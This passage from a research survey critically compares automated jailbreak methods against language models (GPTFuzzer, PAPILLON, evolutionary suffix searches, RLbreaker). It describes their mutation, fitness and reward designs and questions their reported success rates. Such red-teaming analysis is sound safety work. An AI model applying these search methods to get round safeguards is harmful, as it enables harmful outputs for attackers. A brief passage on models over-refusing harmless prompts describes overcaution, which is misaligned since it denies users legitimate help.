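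RoBERTa had an advantage over GPT-4 because it was trained on the same people's labels. Its training data included only ChatGPT's responses to the 77 handwritten templates. In the attack experiments it judged other models' responses to new templates, and the 96.2% doesn't measure its accuracy on those. *NonTextual Target Attack* (2025), one of the later works that use the classifier to judge other attacks, notes that the classifier doesn't take the question as input. It therefore can't determine whether a harmful-looking response answers what was asked.

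### What the handwritten templates already achieved

Yu and colleagues report two success rates. Top-1 ASR is the share of questions on which the single best template works. Top-5 ASR is the share on which at least one of the five best templates works, so it allows five tries per question. Before running any search, they tested the 77 handwritten templates on 100 questions:

| Target model | Top-1 ASR | Top-5 ASR | Questions answered with any template | Templates that never worked |
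| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 99% | 100% | 100 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 99% | 100% | 100 | 3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20% | 47% | 54 | 47 |

On Vicuna, 57 of the 77 templates succeeded on the average question. A search that starts from this pool has almost no room to raise the success rate on Vicuna or ChatGPT, so Llama-2 is the only useful test of the method.

### The 46 questions that resisted

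No handwritten template worked on the other 46 questions for Llama-2. Yu and colleagues ran a separate search on each, with a limit of 500 queries to the target model, and tried four different starting pools:

| Starting templates | Questions answered | Average queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 77 | 43 of 46 | 178 |
| The 30 that had worked on some other question | 45 of 46 | 106 |
| The five best | 46 of 46 | 22 |
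| The 47 that had never worked | 21 of 46 | 359 |

The search clearly did better than the templates had on their own, but it had up to 500 tries per question, compared with 77, and the starting pool made a large difference. The average of 22 queries also leaves out the 7,700 responses the researchers had already collected from Llama-2 to find the five best templates. The 46 searches together took only about 1,000 queries.

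As with AutoDAN, a single false success ends the search and counts as a jailbreak. If the classifier wrongly passed one failed response in a thousand, a search with 500 failed attempts would have a 39% chance of ending in a false success. The classifier's error rate on the labelled responses was 27 in a thousand. It must have been much lower on Llama-2's responses, since 25 of the searches that started from the never-successful templates used all 500 queries without the classifier passing any response. Some of the 46 successes may still be false.

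A later experiment shows that this can be a serious problem. In *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026), GPTFuzzer attacked Vicuna, which was protected by a defence that blocked the attacks it detected. GPTFuzzer reported success in 23 of 50 runs, but a final check confirmed only 10.

### Where "over 90%" comes from

Yu and colleagues report in their abstract success rates of over 90% against ChatGPT and Llama-2, "even with suboptimal initial seed templates". For Llama-2, that figure comes from a different experiment, in which they searched for templates that work on many questions. They tested each new template on all 100 questions and allowed 50,000 queries in total, enough for 500 templates.

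| Starting templates | Top-1 ASR | Top-5 ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None of the search, handwritten templates only | 20% | 47% |
| All 77 | 60% | 87% |
| The 30 that had worked | 47% | 90% |
| The five best | 57% | 96% |
| The 47 that had never worked | 53% | 93% |

So "over 90%" on Llama-2 is the share of questions for which at least one of five templates worked. No single template exceeded 60%. The algorithm also picked the five from hundreds of candidates based on their results on these same 100 questions, so the rates are somewhat inflated.

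The last row is the most informative because it shows that templates that always fail can still be useful starting points. Its 47 templates had a success rate of zero on Llama-2, but the search turned them into a set that did about as well as the others. Having several such templates also seems to help. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test on Vicuna, they had only one, and top-1 ASR reached only about 40%, although Vicuna is a much easier target than Llama-2. On ChatGPT, they had three, and the search found a template that worked on every question.

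### How much the search added

Yu and colleagues renamed the method LLM-Fuzzer in the 2024 version of the paper and ran a cleaner test. They chose 100 new questions on which all 77 handwritten templates failed against both Llama-2-7B-Chat and a newer version of GPT-3.5, so the starting success rate was zero. They ran each experiment five times.

With up to 500 queries per question, the search succeeded on an average of 90 of the 100 questions for Llama-2, taking about 345 queries each. In the 50,000-query experiment, top-1 ASR rose from 0 to 57.8% and top-5 ASR from 0 to 85.0%. Replacing the selection method shows which parts of the search were responsible:

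| How the search picks a template to change | Top-1 ASR | Top-5 ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 34.3% | 55.5% |
| In rotation | 29.2% | 56.6% |
| UCB | 53.8% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary tree search | 50.2% | 78.4% |
| MCTS-Explore | 57.8% | 85.0% |

More than half of the gain came from the basic loop of rewriting templates and keeping those that worked, without any strategy for choosing which to rewrite. Choosing them by a bandit score (UCB) added about 20 points to top-1 ASR. MCTS-Explore added another four, a small improvement given that its own result had a standard deviation of about three points between runs. Plain tree search did slightly worse than UCB.

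None of the five kinds of change was essential. Removing *expand* lowered top-1 ASR the most, by 6.4 points, while removing *rephrase* lowered it by 2.2. But in the 2023 experiments, searches limited to one kind of change did clearly worse than the full method. The best of them, using only *crossover*, reached a top-1 ASR of 47%, compared with 60% for the full method.

The ideas in GPTFuzzer's new templates still came from the handwritten ones, even though the handwritten ones scored zero in the 2024 test. Yu and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation in the 2023 paper. They say that the new templates often share expressions and structures with the old ones, and that it is hard to find a new kind of attack this way.

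The handwritten templates also did well in *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which compared nine attacks on Vicuna, Llama-2 and GPT-3.5. Template-based attacks, which included the same handwritten collection, were more effective overall than those that generate prompts automatically. But the study limited most of the automatic attacks, including GPTFuzzer, to 75 steps per question. This limit probably made GPTFuzzer less effective, since it needed an average of 178 queries per resistant question when it started from all 77 templates.

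### New questions and new models

In the transfer test, Yu and colleagues first ran the search on ChatGPT, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat together, keeping a template only if it worked on all three. They then tested the five best templates on 100 new questions, so that templates weren't scored on the same questions used to choose them.

In the 2023 paper, GPTFuzzer's top-5 ASR was 100% on Vicuna-13B and Baichuan-13B, over 90% on ChatGLM2-6B and around 80% on Llama-2-70B. It was also above 90% on Anthropic's Claude 2 and above 60% on GPT-4, two models the search had not used. On the closed models, the best handwritten templates came second to GPTFuzzer, ahead of GCG.

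One comparison method, which helps isolate the value of feedback, used ChatGPT to rewrite the best handwritten template five times without checking whether the rewrites worked. It did about as well as the handwritten templates, and its top-5 ASR stayed below 20% on the Llama-2 models. Rewriting alone therefore adds little, and GPTFuzzer's advantage must come largely from testing the rewrites and building on the good ones.

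In the 2024 version, top-5 rates again exceeded 80% on several models, including Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B. Top-1 rates were much lower, though they exceeded 40% on eight models. The templates did worst on Gemini 1.0, then a very recent Google model.

### PAPILLON: starting from an empty pool

*Papillon* (2024), by Gong, Li and colleagues, describes a version of the method that starts without templates. In the first stage, a helper model writes templates from scratch for each question, with up to ten attempts by default. Templates that work go into the pool. The second stage returns to the remaining questions and can also adapt templates from the pool, choosing them with MCTS-Explore.

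Humans still contribute, because the helper's instructions describe the general kinds of jailbreak to write. The researchers acknowledge this reliance on human knowledge but consider it minimal.

PAPILLON also has a stricter judge. A RoBERTa classifier first checks whether a response is harmful, and GPT-3.5 then checks whether it answers the question. Adding the GPT-3.5 check raised PAPILLON's success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat from 36% of questions to 58%, as scored separately by GPT-4, presumably because the search no longer stopped at responses that looked harmful but didn't answer the question.

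The same paper re-tested GPTFuzzer with a limit of 100 queries per question and the same GPT-4 scoring. GPTFuzzer reached 90% on Vicuna-7B and 38% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with PAPILLON's 100% and 58%. The 38% is far below GPTFuzzer's original results, but the questions, the judge and the query limit were all different.

This comparison may not be reliable. AutoDAN scored only 20% on Guanaco-7B here, against 98.5% in its own paper, so the competing attacks may have performed worse than they can. PAPILLON's results are also noisy. Its success rate on Gemini-Pro fell from 82% with a limit of 100 queries to 68% with a limit of 150, though extra queries can't make an attack less successful.

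### GPTFuzzer on newer models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRT*, ran GPTFuzzer against 20 much newer models, using HarmBench's standard requests. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, had to give a response the top score on a five-point scale for it to count as a success. These are some of the results for open-weight models:

| Target model | GPTFuzzer's success rate |
| --- | --- |
| ERNIE-4.5-300B | 98.0% |
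| Mistral Large 3 | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 92.0% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 64.0% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 42.5% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 19.0% |

GPTFuzzer's success rates varied just as widely on closed models, from 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 11% for GPT-5.2 to 93% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Against GPT-5.2, it used 9,705 calls and 9.4 million tokens, more than any other attack the researchers measured.

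The highest success rates have the same weakness as the early results on Vicuna. GPTFuzzer succeeded 97% of the time on DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large 3, but an attack that only shows the model examples of compliance, with no search, succeeded 99% of the time on both. The 97% is therefore not evidence that GPTFuzzer's search helped.

MiniMax-M2's low rate should also be interpreted with caution. Several fixed attacks succeeded on 1% of requests or fewer, which suggests that the model is good at refusing familiar jailbreak formats. But PAIR, an attack in which a language model repeatedly revises its prompt based on the target's responses, succeeded 90% of the time.

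## Genetic tests of newer open-weight models in 2026

GPTFuzzer's handwritten templates date from 2023, so developers have had time to train newer models to refuse them. Three studies from 2026 ran new black-box searches on open-weight models ranging from Llama-2 to models released in 2025.

### Unit 42: random rewording of four questions

Unit 42's *Open, Closed and Broken*, published in March 2026, comes from the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The team took four questions about making weapons, one each on a bomb, napalm, ordnance and a torpedo. A program turned each question into 100 variants by making up to 50 small random edits, such as adding or removing words. The team sent these to models from 2024 and 2025, and counted a success when the response contained information about the explosive's ingredients. The table gives the number of successes per 100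 variants:

| Model | Bomb | Napalm | Ordnance | Torpedo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-weight model 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Open-weight model 2 | 20 | 63 | 24 | 75 |
| Closed model | 5 | 16 | 8 | 90 |

A standalone open-source content filter did worst, classifying 97 to 99 of every 100 variants as harmless.

Unit 42 calls its method "genetic algorithm-inspired". The published procedure hardly supports the account in the trade publication Techzine, whose article *AI chatbots can still tell you how to make a bomb* describes generations of prompts that improve by natural selection. Each variant gets all its random edits before the program sends it to the model, and only then does the program calculate a fitness score, such as the number of negative tones in the response. In the PLANT puzzle, this would be like changing letters at random fifty times before checking how many were right.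 Unit 42 says the process can be repeated if necessary, but doesn't explain how the scores would guide the next round. The results therefore measure how well a model's refusals survive random rewording. A search that learned from each response might do considerably better with the same number of tries.

The results also lack a baseline, because Unit 42 doesn't report how the models answered the unedited questions. This matters most for the closed model's 90 successes on torpedoes. Encyclopedias describe the main parts of a torpedo, and the model may have done the same without any edits. Unit 42 also doesn't separate refusals from confused answers, so the first open-weight model's low rates could mean that it refused firmly or that it couldn't make sense of the garbled questions.

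Unit 42 doesn't name the models, so nobody outside the company can check these explanations. Palo Alto Networks sells protection for AI systems, and the article ends by recommending its products. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that models are fragile, though that doesn't make the counts wrong.

### Southampton: a genetic algorithm against an evolution strategy

Feedback plays a much larger part in the method of Sun and Karafili (2026), in *An Evolutionary Black-Box Framework for Adversarial Prompt Generation in Large Language Models*. The two researchers, from the University of Southampton, start with a handwritten jailbreak template and variants of it written by ChatGPT. They put the harmful text into a template and surround it with unrelated passages from books and Wikipedia. The search then scores each prompt by

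$$F = 0.2\,s + 0.8\,h + b$$

Here *s* is the similarity in meaning between the prompt and the original harmful text, which makes the search less likely to drift towards a harmless prompt. The largest part of the score is *h*, a rescaled estimate from Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, of how harmful the exchange is. *b* is a small bonus for wording typical of a cooperative answer.

Sun and Karafili used this score in two kinds of search. The genetic algorithm keeps ten prompts, swaps whole sections between parents, and then changes a few words. The evolution strategy keeps the two best prompts from each round and makes 14 new ones by changing more of their words, without swapping sections. Both searches stop when a response passes keyword matching, or after eight generations.

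Keyword matching is also the judge. These are the success rates, with and without the models' default system prompts:

| Target model | System prompt | No attack | Genetic algorithm | Evolution strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | No | 65.3% | 82.1% | 91.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Yes | 0.9% | 23.5% | 30.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | No | 72.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Yes | 13.2% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
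| Vicuna-7B | Yes | 19.9% | 100% | 100% |

The evolution strategy did at least as well as the genetic algorithm in every row, so crossover doesn't seem to have been essential. But it could also generate more responses per search, up to 112 compared with 80 for the genetic algorithm (population size times number of generations). Its lead on Llama-2 with the system prompt was 39 of the 574 test items.

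On the models that were easier to jailbreak, the search often ended within the first few generations, so much of the success probably came from the starting prompts, as it did with AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer.

The high success rates without any attack suggest a problem with the test items. Sun and Karafili used the half of AdvBench made up of harmful strings, which Zou and colleagues had written as text for a model to output, not as requests to send to it. A model that receives a threat or an insult may answer with confusion or concern, which keyword matching can count as a success. This may be why Llama-2 without a system prompt was counted as failing on 65.3% of the items before the attack began. Sun and Karafili acknowledge that they measured whether the model refused, not whether it did what the attacker wanted.

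Their comparison with AutoDAN seems to have scored the two methods on different test sets. They report that AutoDAN's full version reached 61.3% on Llama-2 with GPT's rewriting turned off, about twice their own best result of 30.3%. They write that this test used AdvBench's 520 harmful requests, but their own success rates and running times are identical to those from the 574 strings, and no number of successes out of 520 rounds to 30.3%. They also don't state whether AutoDAN faced Llama-2's system prompt, which made a very large difference in the table above.

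### GAS-Leak-LLM: evolving a universal suffix

In *GAS-Leak-LLM*, Anifer, Kembu and colleagues (2026) looked for a universal suffix, as Open Sesame had. They attacked Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, two small models from 2024. Some searches started with suffixes made of random tokens, and others with readable sentences that a language model wrote around randomly chosen common words.

The algorithm kept ten suffixes for 100 generations and tested each on 20 AdvBench requests, which takes about 20,000 responses. A response with a listed refusal phrase scored −1. Any other response *r* was scored by comparing its meaning with two reference texts:

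$$\text{score}(r) = \text{sim}(r, \text{target}) - \text{sim}(r, \text{refusal})$$

AdvBench supplies the target for the request, and the refusal is a standard one. A suffix's fitness was its average score.

Anifer and colleagues then tested the suffixes on all 520 AdvBench requests, counting a response as a jailbreak if its score was at least 0.6:

| Suffix | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B |
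| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.96% | 92.88% |
| Evolved on Llama | 17.76% | 88.99% |
| Evolved on Qwen | 13.80% | 91.63% |
| Readable | 19.60% | 90.93% |
| Random tokens | 11.96% | 89.69% |

The 92.88% for Qwen is the rate with no suffix, so it doesn't measure the attack. Every suffix in the table lowered it slightly. The paper introduces both models as safety-aligned but later describes this Qwen model as the base version, without a chat model's refusal training, so a jailbreak had little to overcome.

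Llama is the real test of the suffixes. They helped there, though over 80% of requests still failed. Readable suffixes beat random tokens by nearly eight percentage points, and longer suffixes succeeded 18.36% of the time, compared with 13.20% for shortened ones. Two ways of setting the selection pressure had success rates of 14.61% and 16.95%, a smaller difference that could easily be chance.

Even the gain on Llama is hard to interpret, because the study used the same score to guide the search and to decide what counted as a jailbreak. AdvBench's target responses are short openings that agree to the request, so the score has the same weakness as AutoDAN's loss. A detailed harmful answer could also score poorly because it doesn't resemble one of these openings. The search tested prompts on 20 requests drawn from the 520 used in the final evaluation, whereas Open Sesame kept some requests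 out of its search.

### Do newer models resist better?

In the Southampton results, the newer model was much easier to attack. With system prompts on, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 99.0% of items against Llama-3.2-1B, from 2024, and 23.5% against Llama-2-7B, from 2023. The newer model is also much smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age. When Unit 42 began its work in 2024, it tested a release about four versions older from the same model family and saw comparable success rates, though it says this was not a controlled comparison over time.

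Xu and colleagues provide a better comparison, since they ran GPTFuzzer and 12 other attacks on ten models from 2023 to 2025. GPTFuzzer is the closest of these to the genetic searches above:

| Model | Year | Weights | GPTFuzzer | Average of 13 attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 2023 | Open | 85.0% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 | Open | 87.5% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2024 | Open | 23.0% | 41.6% |
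| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | Open | 88.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | Open | 56.0% | 61.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | Closed | 92.5% | 59.2% |
| o1-mini | 2024 | Closed | 9.0% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 2025 | Closed | 15.5% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | Closed | 64.0% | 23.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | Closed | 1.0% | 23.2% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that recent models are much more robust, but nearly all the improvement in their results is among closed models. The average attack success rate was 61.9% on the oldest open-weight model and 61.8% on the newest.

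One open-weight model from 2025 is limited evidence, and some later models resist jailbreaks far better. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) scored models on three kinds of jailbreak, none of them genetic, with 100 meaning complete resistance. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, ranging from 4 billion to 122 billion parameters, scored between 98.6 and 99.5. Meta's older Llama-3.3-70B scored 47.8. Against PAIR, which repeatedly revises its prompt, Qwen3.5-27B resisted 99% of attempts and Llama-3.3-70B resisted 2%.

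Some of the Qwen3.5 models' resistance may come from refusing too much. On a set of harmless prompts that sound suspicious, Qwen3.5-27B scored 43 out of 100 for responding appropriately, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 95. Anthropic's closed Claude 4.5 was almost exactly as resistant as the Qwen3.5 models but scored 81 on the same prompts, so the trade-off isn't the same for every model.

A newer release can also be easier to jailbreak than the one before it. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three closed models with the same two attacks. The attacks succeeded on 8.19% of attempts against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, compared with 2.72% against Fable 5.

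### How much the topic matters

In Unit 42's test, changing the topic from a bomb to a torpedo raised the attack's success rate against the closed model from 5% to 90%. The attack succeeded less often against the closed model than against the second open-weight model on the other three questions, but more often on torpedoes, so the topic changed which model looked safer. The closed model's average over all four questions is about 30%, or about 10% without the torpedo question. With only one question per topic, the test can't separate the effect of the topic from that of the particular question.

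Anifer and colleagues tested more requests per topic. They found that Llama-3.2-3B was particularly resistant on malware and violence, while attacks on Qwen succeeded at high rates in every category. *LASH* (2026), which combines several existing attacks, found that the most successful method varies with both the target model and the category of harm. An overall success rate therefore depends partly on the mix of requests in the test set, even when the model and the judge stay the same.

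### Does openness predict weakness?

Unit 42 concludes that whether a model is open or closed is "not a reliable indicator" of how strong its guardrails are. It tested two open-weight models and one closed one, which is enough to find exceptions but too few to establish a general tendency. Xu and colleagues' results do show a tendency for open-weight models to be easier to jailbreak. GPTFuzzer's success rate averaged 68% against the five open-weight models and 36% against the five closed ones, though the ranges overlap widely, from 23% to 88.5% for the open models and from 1% to 92.5% for the closed.

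Part of this gap may come from how the models were tested rather than how developers trained them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that providers of hosted models usually add further layers of defence. A test through a provider's service may therefore measure the model and those layers together, whereas a test on downloaded weights usually measures the model alone.

The choice of open-weight model can also exaggerate the gap between open and closed models. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) ran an evolutionary search with much the same budget on three closed models and one open-weight model, Devstral-small-2. Every type of attack succeeded on Devstral, but it is a coding model without dedicated safety training. Like the result for Qwen2.5-3B, this reflects the lack of refusal training rather than the public weights.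 The most resistant closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave ambiguous answers that all received the same middling score, so the scores couldn't guide the search. Mitra classified responses using a list of refusal phrases, which got about 12% of a sample of 50 wrong, and he doesn't claim that Claude would withstand a larger search.

Much stronger evolved attacks narrow the difference. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RedDarwin*, had an AI agent revise and combine whole attack programs instead of individual prompts. They then tested 11 of the evolved attacks on 50 new requests, with one judge for every model. The averages below are calculated from their results:

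| Target model | Weights | Used while evolving the attacks? | Average of 11 attacks | Best single attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Open | Yes | 94% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Open | Yes | 77% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | Yes | 76% | 100% |
| MiniMax M3 | Open | No | 87% | 98% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | Closed | No | 45% | 84% |

Among the models used to develop the attacks, the closed GPT-5.6 Luna resisted them no better than the open DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Gemini resisted much better than MiniMax on average, but for 84% of requests, at least one attack still succeeded against it. For an attacker who can try several methods, the difference between open and closed models would be smaller than the difference in their averages.

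Deniz and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It scored 91.9 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, slightly higher than the company's closed GPT-5, which scored 90.2. Ma and colleagues' evolved attacks succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B 94% of the time.

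## RLbreaker (2024) and its 2026 re-test: an agent that learns which edit to make

GPTFuzzer uses a bandit score to choose which template to change, but it picks the change at random. RLbreaker keeps GPTFuzzer's five kinds of edit and uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to choose among them. Chen, Nie and colleagues (2024) report in *When LLM Meets DRL* that RLbreaker beat AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer on all five open-weight models they attacked. In 2026 another group re-tested the method on newer models and also measured how often the same harmful requests succeeded with no attack, a control missing from the original.

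### Why a learned choice might beat a random one

Chen and colleagues divide search methods into guided and stochastic ones. A guided search uses a rule, such as following a gradient, to decide where to look next. A stochastic search chooses at random, and they put genetic algorithms in this group. An attacker who sees only the model's responses has no gradient to follow, but could train an agent by trial and error and use what it learns as the rule.

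They illustrate the cost of randomness with a grid of *n* × *n* squares, one of which is the target. Someone who visits every square in turn will find it within *n*² visits. Someone who guesses at random, and may guess the same square twice, still has this chance of having missed it after *m* guesses:

$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\Big)^m$$

Setting this to 5% gives *m* ≈ 3*n*². On a 10 × 10 grid, that's about 300 guesses, compared with at most 100 visits for the systematic search.

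The illustration has limited relevance to jailbreaks. The systematic search is unguided and does better only because it never repeats itself. Unlike a genetic algorithm, the random guesser never builds on what worked. A threefold saving would also make little difference in a space as large as that of all possible prompts. Evidence for RLbreaker therefore has to come from its experiments.

### State, action and reward

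RLbreaker works in short episodes. Each one starts with a template and a harmful question, and then goes through these steps:

1. A text encoder turns the current prompt into a vector. This is the state.
2. The agent, a small neural network, assigns a probability to each of the five edits and draws one. This is the action.
3. A helper model, GPT-3.5, rewrites the template as the chosen edit requires.
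4. The target model responds to the new prompt.
5. The program compares the response with a reference answer to the same question, and their similarity is the reward.

During training, an episode ends after five edits or as soon as the reward reaches 0.7.

Chen and colleagues left the target model's response out of the state to save computation, so the agent chooses its next edit without information about whether the last prompt got a flat refusal or nearly worked. Responses affect the agent only through the reward in training, where it learns which edit tends to suit which kind of template. After training, it can't adapt its edits to the target's responses.

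The reward uses the same cosine measure as Open Sesame, but compares the response with a complete answer instead of an agreeing opening. The reference answers come from a version of Vicuna-7B without safety alignment, which will usually answer a harmful question directly. Chen and colleagues wanted the reward to depend on whether the response addresses the question. Neither keyword matching nor a classifier that looks only for harmful content can measure this. If the question is about breaking into a database and the response describes how to attack a sensor, they count the attempt as a failure. They acknowledge that a response can answer the question but score poorly because it does so differently from the reference.

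The reward can also be high when an attack fails. On Llama-2-70B-Chat, responses to PAIR's prompts had an average similarity of 0.70 to the reference answers, the level at which RLbreaker ends a training episode, but GPT-4 judged PAIR successful on fewer than 1% of the questions. A refusal that discusses the topic probably shares enough vocabulary with a real answer for the encoder to rate the two as similar.

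As written, the objective also rewards a string of near misses more than a quick success. If the first edit works and the response has a similarity of 0.75, the episode ends and the agent has collected 0.75. Five near misses at 0.65 would have earned it 3.25, or slightly less after discounting, which gives later rewards a lower weight. This may not have mattered much in practice, because an agent that can only choose among five general edits has little control over how close a response comes.

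### Dense and sparse rewards

A similarity score is a dense reward, meaning that nearly every attempt gets a number that reflects how well it did. A sparse reward is zero until the attack works. In the PLANT puzzle, counting the correct letters would be a dense reward, and hearing only "right" or "wrong" would be a sparse one.

*RL-JACK* (2024) presents a companion attack by largely the same researchers, in which the agent chooses among ten strategies. It explains that when an agent writes a suffix token by token and is rewarded only for avoiding refusal phrases, almost all possible suffixes earn nothing, so the agent can end up searching at random. RLbreaker's agent chooses among five edits for at most five steps, which leaves only 3,125 full-length sequences, although the helper model can carry out each edit in many ways.

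Chen and colleagues tried a token-by-token agent on two models, and it had a success rate of zero.

### How PPO trains the agent

RLbreaker trains its agent with a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. The policy is updated after each batch of episodes, and changing it too much at once is risky because the batch was collected under the old policy and gives little evidence of how a very different one would perform.

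Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by limiting how much the policy can gain from any one change. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

A ratio of 1 means no change. The advantage *A* measures how much better the action turned out than expected, and is negative for a disappointing one. PPO maximises

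$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\Big]$$

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. With ε = 0.2, the value Schulman and colleagues suggest, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

Take an edit that the old policy chose 20% of the time:

| Advantage | New probability | ρ | ρ*A* | Clipped version | What PPO counts |
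| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | 24% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| +1 | 40% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| −1 | 10% | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| −1 | 40% | 2.0 | −2.0 | −1.2 | −2.0 |

When the edit worked well, raising its probability from 20% to 24% improves the score, but raising it further to 40% adds nothing. When the edit worked badly, lowering its probability improves the score only down to 16%. The formula takes the minimum so that the full penalty applies when the new policy has made a bad edit much more likely, as in the last row, and training then pushes that probability back down.

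Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other penalty, the average was −0.39, mainly because of a very bad result on one task.

PPO normally computes the advantage by training a second network to predict the total reward from each state, then subtracting that prediction from the total the agent received. RLbreaker uses the total itself as the advantage. Since cosine similarities between texts are nearly always positive, almost every edit the agent tries then counts as good, to varying degrees, which usually makes learning noisier. Chen and colleagues argue that an inaccurate prediction would do more harm. When they trained an agent against Vicuna-7B both ways, the mean reward was higher and steadier without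 the second network.

### Testing with many restarts

Chen and colleagues trained RLbreaker on 40% of AdvBench's 520 requests and tested it on the rest. Each attack on a test request starts from a template produced during training. The agent edits the template up to five times, and GPT-4 judges each response. If no edit succeeds, the attack starts again from another template.

The limit on these attempts was 200 templates per question for the Vicuna models, 500 for Llama-2-7B and Mixtral, and 1,000 for Llama-2-70B. A thousand templates with five edits each would allow 5,000 responses to a single question. But Chen and colleagues also say that they limited each attack to 10,000 responses from the target in total, including RLbreaker's training. The two limits are hard to reconcile, because RLbreaker failed on about 148 questions for Llama-2-70B, and even if those questions had used all 10,000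 responses, each would have had only about 67, or 13 templates. The training may have produced far fewer than 1,000 templates, in which case the attack would have used all of them.

Even 67 tries is a lot more than some competing attacks had. PAIR had 15 per question (three conversations of five rounds each). GPTFuzzer is the most useful comparison because it had the same total limit as RLbreaker, also covering both training and testing, and took about as long to run on Llama-2-70B (729 minutes, compared with 704 for RLbreaker). It also has the same edits, so the main intended difference is how the attack chooses among them.

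### Results on open-weight models

These are the success rates on the test questions, as judged by GPT-4:

| Target model | RLbreaker | AutoDAN | GPTFuzzer | GCG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 100% | 73.4% | 71.6% | 85.9% |
| Vicuna-13B | 91.3% | 80.3% | 80.9% | 69.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 74.1% | 45.9% | 45.0% | 50.3% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 52.5% | 14.7% | 15.0% | 6.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 100% | 67.5% | 56.9% | 11.9% |

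RLbreaker's lead is largest on Llama-2-70B, where it succeeded three and a half times as often as GPTFuzzer. With about 300 test questions, differences this large aren't due to the choice of questions. But Chen and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so we can't tell how much the results would vary if they trained the agent again.

The RLbreaker paper also reports results on the 50 test questions that a toxicity classifier scored highest. On these, RLbreaker succeeded 40% of the time against Llama-2-70B, compared with 6% for AutoDAN and 4% for GPTFuzzer. The paper describes these as the most harmful questions, but the classifier detects language such as insults, threats and obscenity, so a politely worded question about a dangerous chemical could score low.

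The comparison may understate how well the competing attacks can perform. Chen and colleagues used the simpler version of AutoDAN, without the word-level search. They gave GPTFuzzer Llama-2-7B-Chat as its helper model, while RLbreaker used GPT-3.5, although switching RLbreaker's helper to Llama-2-7B-Chat made no significant difference to its results. GPTFuzzer's 71.6% on Vicuna-7B still looks low, because in the GPTFuzzer paper the handwritten templates alone got the model to answer all 100 questions, though a different judge scored those responses.

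### Each attack does best on its own judge

RLbreaker has another advantage in these results, because GPT-4 both ends its search and scores it. AutoDAN stops when a response passes keyword matching, and GPTFuzzer stops when its RoBERTa classifier finds a response harmful. Either may stop too early, at a response that GPT-4 later rejects. Chen and colleagues also scored the attacks with those two judges:

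| Target and judge | RLbreaker | AutoDAN | GPTFuzzer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-70B, GPT-4 | 52.5% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Llama-2-70B, GPTFuzzer's classifier | 79.2% | 14.7% | 78.8% |
| Llama-2-70B, keyword matching | 10.1% | 26.5% | 0.9% |
| Mixtral, GPT-4 | 100% | 67.5% | 56.9% |
| Mixtral, GPTFuzzer's classifier | 90.3% | 59.7% | 100% |
| Mixtral, keyword matching | 41.3% | 82.2% | 80.0% |

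On Mixtral, RLbreaker and GPTFuzzer each score highest with the judge they use to decide when to stop searching. On Llama-2-70B, RLbreaker's large lead over GPTFuzzer disappears when GPTFuzzer's classifier is used for scoring. Chen and colleagues write that RLbreaker scored highest with this classifier on every model, but it came second on Mixtral.

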